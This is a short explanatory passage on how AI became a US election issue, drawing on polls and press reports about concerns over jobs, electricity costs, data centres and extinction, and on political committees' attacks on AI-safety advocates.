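AI became an election issue mainly for reasons other than the fear of extinction. Axios noted in September that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the fear of extinction and the even stronger opposition to data centres as separate objections to the same technology. Voters had no obvious party to turn to on either issue. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better at it.

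The Los Angeles Times reported in October that data centres featured prominently in major election races. The argument over extinction also entered politics. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump called people in AI safety "doomers" and accused them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The September and October polls recorded people's opinions of AI rather than their reasons for voting, so they can't show how much AI contributed to the result.
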